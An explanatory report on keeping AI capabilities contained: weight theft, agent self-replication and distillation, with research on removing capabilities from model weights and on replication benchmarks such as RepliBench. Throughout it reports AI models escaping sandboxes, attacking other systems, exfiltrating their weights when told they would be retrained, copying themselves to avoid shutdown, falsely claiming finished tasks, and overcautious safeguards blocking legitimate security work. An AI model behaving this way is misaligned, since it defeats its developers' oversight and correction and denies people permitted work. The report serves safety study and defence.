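# Containing AI capabilities: self-replication, weight theft and distillation

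## What has to be contained, and how a capability spreads

AI containment is the practice of keeping a trained model's capabilities within the machines and uses its developer has chosen. A capability, such as writing software or finding security holes in it, can get past those limits in three ways. Someone can copy the file that holds the model. A model with control over tools can set up a working copy of itself on another machine. Anyone who can put questions to the model can train a second model on its answers. Engineers and researchers have built barriers against each, mostly in separate bodies of work, and no established protocol combines them.

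### One request, from user to answer

A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that together encode what the model can do. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on a computer that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. This computer is called the *inference server*, and for a commercial model it is usually in a data centre.

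*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows how the other parts fit around the server by following one request through Codex, a program from the AI company OpenAI that writes and edits software on the user's own computer. Suppose the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. A program on the user's machine, the *harness*, first puts other text in front of the request: general instructions, a list of the tools that the model may call (a command shell, a web search), a note on file permissions and network access, and the name of the current folder. The harness sends all of this over the internet to the inference server. The server arranges it into one long text, the *prompt*, and converts the prompt into *tokens*, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. From these the model computes new tokens one after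 another, a step called *inference*, and the server turns them back into text.

In this example the first output is a *tool call*, a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, since the model cannot, then adds the file's contents to the conversation and sends it all to the server again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for a single request, and it stops when the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call. By then the commands have already changed files on the user's disk, which may matter more than the message.

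A model connected to tools in this way is an *agent*. The usual precaution is to run its commands in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files, machines and networks they can reach. Codex's sandbox covers only the shell that Codex supplies, so tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

The weights stay on the server throughout. Only text passes between the two machines, and OpenAI keeps some of it unreadable to the user. Many current models produce a *reasoning trace*, intermediate text that precedes the final answer. In Bolin's walk-through, the server returns a short, readable summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block. The harness sends the block back with its next request, and the server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

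### Three routes to a new place

The most direct way to take a capability is to steal the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024), cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. At that rate, GPT-4's training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are old, but the large gap between training and running costs matters more than the exact amounts. US senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley made a similar point in an April 2026 letter to nine AI companies, which Banks's office published under the title *Senator Banks Raises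 Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). They said that losing weights is more like losing the finished product than losing a blueprint.

To prevent weight theft, a developer has to secure the storage and servers that hold the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes an intruder who has already broken into an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, but who has no physical access and so cannot plug in a USB drive. The intruder has to send the file out over the server's own network, and part of the file is worth far less than the whole. A leading model's weights can run to terabytes, so the developer has a fair chance of noticing the transfer. Even so, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports on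 a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Someone who steals a model's weights still has to install and run them. In *self-replication*, an AI agent does this itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the application code and the software environment in which they run. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, installing them on new computers, acquiring the money or computing power to run more copies, and keeping hold of those computers while evading human control.

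*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates two ways that self-replication can begin. A person may release an agent to spread, much as people already release computer worms, or an agent may begin on its own initiative, which the paper treats as the harder case because more barriers stand in its way. Every model that completed the whole chain in the paper's experiments is publicly available. An agent built on an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download, doesn't need to steal them. If the weights are on a closed server, the agent has to steal them before it can replicate. Either way, the agent has to get past its own sandbox, if it has one, and then past the defences of any machine it takes over.

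An agent can escape without replicating, because its commands can reach a stranger's computer while its weights stay where they were. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out. A developer can stop an escaped agent by cutting it off from the inference server, but that doesn't stop a replica that has its own weights on someone else's hardware.

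*Distillation* spreads a capability without moving any files. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as one model (the *student*) learning to replicate the knowledge and capabilities of another (the *teacher*) by training on its outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and with full access they can train the student on the teacher's internal activations as well as its text. An outsider usually has only the outputs, and often breaks the developer's terms of use by training on them. The student's quality depends partly on how many outputs the outsider collects and how much computing power is available for training. The Frontier Model Forum names reasoning traces as a prime target because they show how the teacher reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. That is one reason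 for a developer to send the trace as an encrypted block.

The actor in this case is a customer, or someone posing as one. The capability leaves through the *API*, the interface that the developer deliberately opened so that the server could accept requests and return answers.

| Route | What moves | Who acts | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | The weight file, up to terabytes | A thief, from outside or on the staff | The storage, servers and network that hold the weights |
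| Self-replication | Weights, harness and software environment | An agent, on its own initiative or because a person released it | The agent's sandbox, then the defences of the machine that receives the copy |
| Distillation | Answers and, where visible, reasoning traces | A customer, or someone posing as one | The API, open by design; often also the terms of use |

### Why a barrier on one route leaves the others open

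Even if a developer makes a model's weight file impossible to copy, an attacker can still train a student model on the answers the developer sells. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) measures such an attacker by the number of calls to the teacher and the number of distinct prompts available. Neither depends on how well the developer guards the file.

One sensible way to protect a model's weights relies on the same kind of access that distillers use. RAND observed that most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights freely, so a developer can let them reach the model only through an interface that resists copying. This protects well against theft, because a thief would have to move terabytes of data through a narrow channel, but it does nothing to stop distillation, which needs only the text that the interface is built to provide. RAND recognised this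 gap and excluded the misuse of legitimate APIs from its study.

Conversely, encrypting the reasoning trace makes distillation harder, but an intruder on the server can still steal the model that writes the traces. A sandbox restricts an agent's commands, which doesn't stop weight thieves or customers distilling the model, since neither needs to go through it. Limiting how much data can leave the inference server hinders both human thieves and replicating agents, because both have to move the same large file, but it does little to prevent distillation.

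Capabilities also spread without anyone crossing these boundaries. A developer may publish the weights, or a rival may learn the methods and train its own model. The methods are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). Because this knowledge is held in documents, conversations and people's heads, RAND gave it a separate set of security levels in addition to those for weights. RAND's levels concern theft, *RepliBench* tests what agents can do, and the Frontier Model Forum's brief catalogues ways to distil, so a developer who wants protection against all these risks has to combine the guidance.

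### What containment is for, and what it costs

One motive for containment is the fear of losing control. The AI Security Institute warns that autonomous replication could be especially hard to reverse, because the copies would run on machines the developer does not operate.

Misuse is a more familiar worry, and it applies to all three routes. A company that runs its own model can watch for abuse and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned and reported the accounts. No company can cut off access to a copy on someone's private computer, and the copy's owner can remove its safeguards. A distilled student may never have had safeguards, since it can pick up the teacher's coding ability while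 learning little, if any, of its safety training.

The third motive is money and national advantage. Distillation lets a competitor catch up without paying the full cost of development, and governments now treat this as a security matter. Intelligence Community News reported in *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* that on 8 September 2026 the three US agencies accused China-based companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, though their advisory also recognised distillation as a legitimate technique. This motive complicates the other two, because a developer that restricts access for safety also protects its revenue, and outsiders will often find it hard to tell which reason was decisive.

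The case against containment is that it also takes capabilities away from legitimate users. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They conceded "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers have. Some of the signatories sell the chips and cloud services on which open models run, so their motives are also mixed. A recent incident at Hugging Face supports their argument. After a containment failure in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company, its staff tried to investigate using advanced closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified their reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. The staff used open-weight models instead.

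Containment also burdens researchers and ordinary customers. Every distillation method in the Frontier Model Forum's brief has benign uses. Someone who asks a model to explain step by step how it graded an answer may be stealing its reasoning or checking its work, and a filter that blocks the theft will also block some of the checking. Security also slows work inside the laboratories. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the highest levels of protection for methods could require isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Such demands may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly stand only at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels for weights. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes that finding to the Financial Times, whose report Reuters could not verify.

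### Two meanings of isolating reasoning

Much of a model's value and danger comes from its ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. Could a developer isolate that ability and leave the rest of the model in general use? The question has two meanings, which require different evidence.

It can refer to a separable part inside the model. If some identifiable portion of the weights did the reasoning, while others stored facts or produced grammatical sentences, a developer might lock that portion away or release a model without it. Only experiments on the insides of models can show whether such a portion exists.

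Containment can also refer to a boundary around the whole model. This approach controls what goes into the model, what comes out and what its commands can access, and it assumes nothing about the model's internals. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an example. It divides an agent into a "brain", which is the entire model together with its harness, and "hands", which are the sandboxes and tools. In an earlier design, code that the model had written ran in the same environment as access credentials, so an attacker who slipped instructions into the model's input could obtain the credentials just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach. This change would work equally well wherever in the weights the reasoning takes place.

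Reasoning traces make the two meanings easy to confuse. Encrypting a trace withholds only text, although it may look as though the developer has isolated the reasoning itself. The ability that produced the text is still in the weights and shapes every answer the server sends, including those used to train a student model.

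## Whether reasoning can be separated inside a model

Experiments so far offer little hope of confining a model's reasoning to one part of its weights. Researchers have partly separated reasoning from memorised facts, but their method removes the facts and leaves the reasoning, while containment would require removing the reasoning. Others have trained models so that knowledge of one subject, such as virology, collects in weights that can be deleted later. This works fairly well for subjects at small scale, but looks much less promising for reasoning, or for a practical skill such as setting up a copy of a model on another machine, because so many other abilities depend on the same weights.

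### Removing the facts and keeping the logic

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A small change to the weights may raise the loss steeply in one direction and hardly affect it in another. The *curvature* in a direction is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move that way. Recall of a memorised sentence is fragile, so the loss on that sentence bends sharply when certain weights move. But each memorised sentence depends on different directions, so these sharp bends mostly average out over many texts, while directions that matter for many texts keep their curvature.

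In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used this difference to edit OLMo-2, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights. Its training data is public, so they could check what it had memorised. They estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. In three of the model's 32 layers (the stages that text passes through), they removed the flattest directions and kept those that made up 60% of the total curvature. The edit cut the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. On historical quotations, which the researchers had not used in choosing the edit, the figure fell to 16.1%.

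Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Kind of task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Logic and recall do seem to rely on different weights, at least in part, but the edit that impaired recall also impaired arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Most people would call that problem an exercise in reasoning, so this method separates some parts of reasoning from others, rather than all reasoning from recall. The edit also affected some facts more than others. The model could still name countries' largest cities about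 as well as before, but its accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78%. Facts that appear often in training seem less likely to be lost.

Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased anything permanently, and they expect memorised text to resurface with further training. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text (its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.0 to 22.8). The bigger difficulty for containment is that the model's logic survived because it uses directions that many kinds of text share. To delete it by the same method, a developer would have to remove those shared directions. The team didn't try this, but by their account of curvature, the model would probably lose much of its command of language too.

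### What reasoning training adds

Reasoning might also be separable by stage of training. Developers usually make a reasoning model by first training a *base model* to predict text, then training it further to work through problems. The second stage often uses *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. If the second stage supplied the reasoning, a developer could publish the base model and withhold the changes made by that stage.

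Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of that difference the base model already contained, using nine pairs of base and reasoning models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. They first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 groups according to the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. The groups correspond to recognisable moves such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. For each group, they then found a vector that pushed the base model towards that move when added to its activations.

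They used these vectors to build a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Wherever the two would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add and roughly how strongly. The base model's weights do not change.

For the four models trained purely by RL, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between base and reasoning model, with vectors acting on only 5–12% of tokens. One base model with 32 billion weights solved 69.5% of a set of school word problems on its own and 95.5% with the vectors, compared with 97.2% for the version trained by RL. On harder competition-style problems, the vectors raised its score from 61.1% to 81.8%, compared with 95.8% for the RL-trained version. Random vectors of the same size made the base models perform worse than they did unaided, so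 the gains depended on the particular directions of the original vectors.

But for the four models that had learned to reason by distillation from a stronger model's traces, the hybrids closed only about 11% of the gap, and the two smallest gained essentially nothing. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model *when* to use moves it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their search for vectors may work less well on distilled models. Since their groups lean towards mathematics, the result may also not extend to tasks such as legal argument or planning a break-in.

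Someone with only the base weights can't build this hybrid, because it needs the reasoning model running alongside the base model. But they can do the RL themselves, and the four RL models in the study came from a project that published its method. Venhoff and colleagues also cite work in which adapters that changed very few weights recovered 73–90% of reasoning performance. For models of this size, releasing the base model but withholding the reasoning model would do little to stop others from gaining the reasoning ability.

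This suggests that a developer shouldn't expect an ordinary model to contain a separable reasoning part, since much of the ability to reason is present before the training that seems to create it. It doesn't prove that no such part exists, and the models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

### Confining a subject to chosen weights

A developer might instead create the separable part deliberately, by controlling which weights learn from which text. The method for this is *gradient routing*, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*. In ordinary training, the computer works backwards from the loss to find how each weight should change. These changes make up the *gradient*, and any text can alter any weight. Gradient routing places a mask on the backward pass, and the mask depends on the text:

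$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}(z)\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}$$

Here *L* is the loss on a training example *z*, *v* is a point in the network, and the sum runs over the points *u* that *v* feeds into. The only new term is α, which the developer sets. A value of 1 lets the learning signal through and 0 blocks it. When α is 1 everywhere, the equation is the normal rule for training a neural network.

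In their main test, Cloud and colleagues trained a tiny model of 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to make it bad at stories about forests. They labelled every story that contained "forest", "tree" or "woodland", about a fifth of the total, and added spare neurons to some layers. On selected tokens in the labelled stories, they reduced the learning rate of the original neurons, so that most of the learning went into the spare ones. After training, they deleted the spare neurons and trained the model briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

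Leaving the forest stories out of the training data gave a more durable result than gradient routing when the labels covered every such story, but gradient routing removed more when the labels missed some. Gradient routing also reduced the model's general ability somewhat, and the reduction grew with the amount of text routed.

The advantage with incomplete labels comes from an effect they call *absorption*. In another model, they routed a single token, "California", to one dimension of the activations. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. Their explanation is that once a region of the network holds useful features for a subject, the model uses those features on related text too. This already makes its predictions on that text fairly good, so training does less to develop the same features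 in the rest of the network.

In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially harmed general ability more than virology, raising the loss by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages and by 1.69 on text about dangerous biology. After 32 steps of repair and an attempt to restore the virology by retraining on two documents, the remaining increases were 0.03 for ordinary text and 0.18 for biology. The lasting damage was mostly to the intended subject, but it was modest, and retraining on only two documents is a weak attack.

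Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the technique. Blocking the signal partway through the network, as the earlier version does, also disturbs the learning of weights that the developer meant to leave alone, and some of the protected weights still learn from the labelled text. Their version, *selective gradient masking*, computes the whole gradient as usual and only then discards the unwanted changes. They used it to remove biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia:

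1. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology: one of its 32 attention heads (the components that relate tokens to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 units in its other main block.
2. Using Wikipedia's own topic classifier, they labelled biology articles, which supplied 3.7% of the tokens. They marked a tenth of the remaining text as safe and left the rest unlabelled.
3. On biology articles, the whole model made the prediction, but only the reserved weights changed.
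4. On text marked safe, they set the reserved weights to zero while the model made its prediction, so that the other weights learned to manage without them.
5. On unlabelled text, training ran as normal.
6. At the end they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The loss in performance was equivalent to training with 5 or 6% less compute. It was larger in a separate experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual model. That model's English ended up about as good as that of a conventionally filtered model 80% of the way through its training.

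To see whether the biology had really gone, Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on biology until they matched one that had never lost it:

| Method of removal | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
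| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. Undoing the masking took about two thirds of that amount, which is close to teaching the model the subject again. Some of this resistance arose because the masked model was slightly worse in general. When the researchers compared it with an equally weak model whose training data excluded only the biology articles, the two relearned biology at similar rates in the later stages.

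Absorption also worked. In the bilingual experiment, the surviving weights learned only about as much from 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with models of up to 5 billion weights. The researchers added small modules beside each layer instead of reserving weights inside it, with one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for a company's private code). In the version with 800 million weights, virology text always updates the virology module and updates the shared weights half the time. On general text, training sometimes switches on a randomly chosen module, so that the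 shared weights learn to work with or without it. After training, the developer can switch each module on for one customer and off for another. One training run therefore replaces the five needed to produce five separately filtered models.

Roland and colleagues score each model by its *compute ratio*, the fraction of normal training after which an ordinary model predicts a given kind of text equally well. In a small test on children's stories, a modular model scored 0.61 on one topic after the module for that topic was switched off. A model never trained on the topic scored 0.65. Both scores are well above zero because much of predicting any text is predicting ordinary language. The modular model's advantage was clearest when the researchers labelled only half the training data. It then scored 0.60 on the topics it was supposed to lack, whereas a filtered model scored 0.85 because it had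 learned from the unlabelled half much of what the filter was meant to keep out.

From 50 million to 5 billion weights, the modular models performed much like the filtered ones, and both fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects as size increased. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker for the largest models. The two largest sizes had one training run each, and the largest gave an odd result on virology, which the researchers attribute to its settings. Their retraining attack used only about half a million tokens. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. This matters here because that training includes RL, and no one has checked whether RL keeps the modules separate.

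Someone can label the text that teaches virology, biology or Spanish, but not the text that teaches reasoning. To route reasoning, a developer would have to decide which documents teach it. Mathematical proofs do, but so do court judgments, bug reports and detective novels. If the developer labelled only the proofs, routing might confine just a certain style of mathematics. Labelling everything that contains an argument would send a large share of human writing to the weights the developer plans to delete.

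### Filtering before training and unlearning after it

In the comparisons above, the standard to beat is *data filtering*, which means leaving unwanted text out of the training data so that there is nothing to remove later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to try to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. A keyword search flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the smaller set for the final stage. A more lenient version sent the flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier, which kept about half of them. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation, and the team found no loss in unrelated abilities.

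The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Attackers usually need only several hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training. Some of these safeguards fail even without an attack. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on harmless Wikipedia text, the ones they had added quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained none of the missing knowledge.

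Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt, a weakness that is very relevant to agents. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each answerable from the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. They lacked the facts but could still read and draw conclusions, much like OLMo-2 after Merullo's edit. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, stopped the models from using the summaries. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

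Filtering also has to happen before an expensive training run. *Unlearning* instead trains a finished model a little further to suppress what it shouldn't know, for example by pushing its predictions on the unwanted text towards random guesses. It needs very few labelled examples, but the 50 steps in the table above suggest that more training can quickly undo it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model of 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave nearly identical outputs, even on Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when they retrained both models on Korean, it learned the language far faster than the English-only model, so its weights still held something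 useful that did not show up in its outputs. A developer therefore can't certify that a capability is gone just by asking the model questions; someone also has to try to restore it.

The same experiment suggested that distillation, which can let capabilities escape, can also help a developer leave one out of a new model. Lee and colleagues trained a randomly initialized model to imitate the English-only model. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, since it had no old weights to draw on. They got a similar improvement when the teacher was a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The student learned the teacher's remaining abilities but not the suppressed ones, and in some tests it resisted retraining nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

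The student also inherits the teacher's flaws. Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. One unlearning method left a teacher with 80% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 1.3% on those it was meant to lose. Another left a teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and that teacher's student was less robust.

Training a complete new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version. They partly scramble the unlearned model and then use distillation to repair it:

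$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

The symbol θ stands for the weights, *N* for random noise and β for the strength of the noise. Here α is a mixing fraction: at 0 the model keeps its old weights, and as α approaches 1 almost nothing of them remains. More scrambling takes more compute to repair but makes the removal last longer. In tests on small models and artificial tasks, the method at its strongest setting matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

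Of the experiments in this research, the arithmetic test came closest to removing a kind of reasoning. It worked because every problem could be clearly labeled by whether it contained a multiplication. The skills that matter for containment are rarely that easy to label.

### Removing what replication requires

A developer may want a useful coding agent that can't replicate itself. But much of replication is routine work. The agent logs in to a remote machine, copies some very large files, installs software packages and drivers, starts a server program and checks that it responds. An agent putting a chatbot on a rented server for a customer follows the same steps in nearly the same order, and the command that copies a folder of weights can also copy a database backup.

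None of the researchers above chose replication as their target, so what would happen is partly guesswork. The first decision is what to label.

The developer could label only documents about AI systems copying themselves, computer worms, and tests such as *RepliBench*. There are relatively few of these, and removing them would reduce the model's general ability only slightly. But the model would keep every routine skill on the list, along with the reasoning it needs to combine them. If some detail were missing, an agent with web access could read the installation manual, just as the filtered biology models made good use of a paper's summary. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model that can search offers little extra to a person who could search for the same thing. That is somewhat reassuring when the worry is a human learning to make a weapon, but not when the agent itself carries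 out the task.

A broad label would cover server administration, file transfer and software installation. It would remove more of what replication needs, but also much of what customers pay for, because a coding agent needs these skills for its work. In the Wikipedia experiment, leaving out medicine, chemistry and environmental science along with biology made the model worse on those subjects than leaving out biology alone. Anyone who had the weights could also easily retrain the model in the removed skills, because manuals and technical forums offer a practically unlimited supply of suitable text.

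Gradient masking may not isolate replication if the developer labels only the most obvious documents and relies on absorption for the rest. Absorption captures whatever uses the same features, and replication appears to have few features of its own. The reserved weights might also learn ordinary server administration, so deleting them would remove that ability too. Or the main weights might learn replication from the far larger quantity of ordinary technical text, and the skill would survive the deletion. Cloud and colleagues admit that removing one capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing could make this tradeoff less severe.

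That leaves access control, in which the developer switches on a server-administration module only for customers who need it. Access control suits virology, since a vaccine laboratory needs a virology module and a homework helper doesn't, but it suits replication badly. Most customers who need server administration also give the model a command shell and a network connection, which an agent needs in order to replicate. The module would therefore be on where the danger is greatest, and withholding it from other customers would mainly restrict models that had no means of copying anything. Access control would still have some benefit for agents with narrow jobs. An agent that sorts invoices doesn't need to know how to configure servers, and it would be safer without that knowledge if it escaped its sandbox.

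Some knowledge does look easier to separate, such as how to exploit a security flaw or hide a program from a machine's owner. An agent needs this knowledge to steal weights or take over a computer, but most customers don't need it. Roland and colleagues come closest to separating it with a cybersecurity module trained on research papers, but they measured how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could break into anything. Defenders also need this knowledge, and a model without it would have been no more use to Hugging Face's staff than the closed models that blocked their investigation. An agent built on an open-weight model wouldn't need to steal weights, and if someone lent it a computer, it wouldn't need to break into one either. It would then need only the routine skills that every coding agent must have.

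## What self-replication requires and how often models achieve it

Since 2024, researchers have measured how often AI agents can copy themselves, and success rates have risen quickly. In a May 2026 experiment, the strongest closed model tested broke into a second machine and started a working copy of another developer's model there in 81% of the runs it did not refuse. But none of the tests described here required a closed model to take its own weights from its developer's servers.

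### Four requirements

A copy needs a machine with enough graphics processors (GPUs) to run the model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two high-end GPUs, which cost $5–8 an hour to rent according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needs one GPU at $1–2 an hour. An agent that rents a machine has to open an account, pay, and perhaps pass an identity check. An agent that doesn't rent has to break into a machine with suitable GPUs, or somebody has to lend it one.

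The agent also needs the weights, which for an open-weight model may be sitting in a folder that it can already read.

The new machine then has to run both an inference server and a harness. Copying only the harness is easy, but the new harness would still send its requests to the old server. If OpenAI switched off the server running one of its models, for example, both the original agent and the copy would stop. This is why Pan, Dai and colleagues tested only open-weight models in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024).

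Finally, to keep running, the copy has to keep access to its machine after the owner notices the electricity bill or the rent comes due.

Ordering an agent to copy itself tests only its capability. To test its inclination, experimenters have to give it some other task and see whether it copies itself along the way. There is some evidence of inclination, mostly from tests designed to provoke it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a controlled test by Greenblatt, Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

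### The first complete copies

Pan, Dai and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion) ten trials each to make a running copy of itself on the same machine. Llama succeeded in five and Qwen in nine, and neither refused. But the researchers started each agent in a folder that held its own code and weights, on a machine with eight GPUs and room for two copies, so the trials mainly tested whether the agent could start the copy.

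In three trials, the Llama agent didn't work out how to replicate. In one of them, it failed to recognise that the copy needed its own inference server, and it sometimes started a dummy server and treated that as the copy's model. In another failed trial, an agent shut down its own inference server, apparently to clear a conflict between programs, which ended its run.

The same team also reported that an agent had avoided shutdown by replicating first. But the researchers had added code that caught the shutdown signal and ordered the agent to copy itself, so the result provides little evidence of what the agent would do without that instruction.

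In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended their earlier test to 32 models. They asked each agent to set up a copy of itself in a separate, walled-off environment on the same physical server. The agent had to log in, transfer the files, install missing software and start both programs. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded in at least one of their ten trials. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion, and only models above a certain score on a general benchmark succeeded. The team also reported cases in which an agent copied itself without being explicitly told to, after learning during an unrelated task that humans intended to shut it down.

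OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models shortly before and reported that these models could complete only a few of the component tasks. The Fudan team had modified the usual harness to make the model plan three steps ahead, which may explain part of the difference. Fudan's agents had permission to use the target machine from the start, so the trials did not test whether they could find or break into one.

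*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "replication" broadly. It set eight models five small tasks, such as duplicating the agent's program file or scheduling it to restart, and the models passed 26 of the 40 attempts. They copied only the agent's program, not the model behind it, because the environment had one gigabyte of disk space and several of the models were closed. The overall score also rewards speed and efficiency so heavily that a model passing two tasks tied for first place with one that passed all five.

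### Testing the parts separately

*RepliBench* tests each requirement separately. It has 20 task families, which contain 86 tasks by one of the institute's counts and 65 by another. The tasks include signing up for a cloud account, moving cryptocurrency, passing an identity check, taking weights from servers with various levels of protection, and setting up copies that can make further copies.

The AI Security Institute ran seven models through it in 2025. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, or on 9 of 20 when given only the hardest versions. These scores are *pass@10*, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model completes a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then:

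$$\text{pass@}10 = 1-(1-p)^{10}$$

A score of 50% therefore requires a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. That is enough for an agent that can retry a failed software installation for hours. It would be much less useful against a server with intrusion alarms, where the first failure may prevent any further attempts.

The models did well at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to get past the more realistic defences around weights and to build copies that would keep running. Some of the scores may be too low, because models occasionally claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, or stopped cooperating after noticing the environment was simulated.

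The institute draws a deliberately one-sided conclusion from *RepliBench*. If a model can't do all the component tasks, it probably can't replicate, which gives a developer some evidence of safety. But a model that can do every task might still fail to combine them. For example, if replication took four independent steps and an agent completed each 60% of the time, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts.

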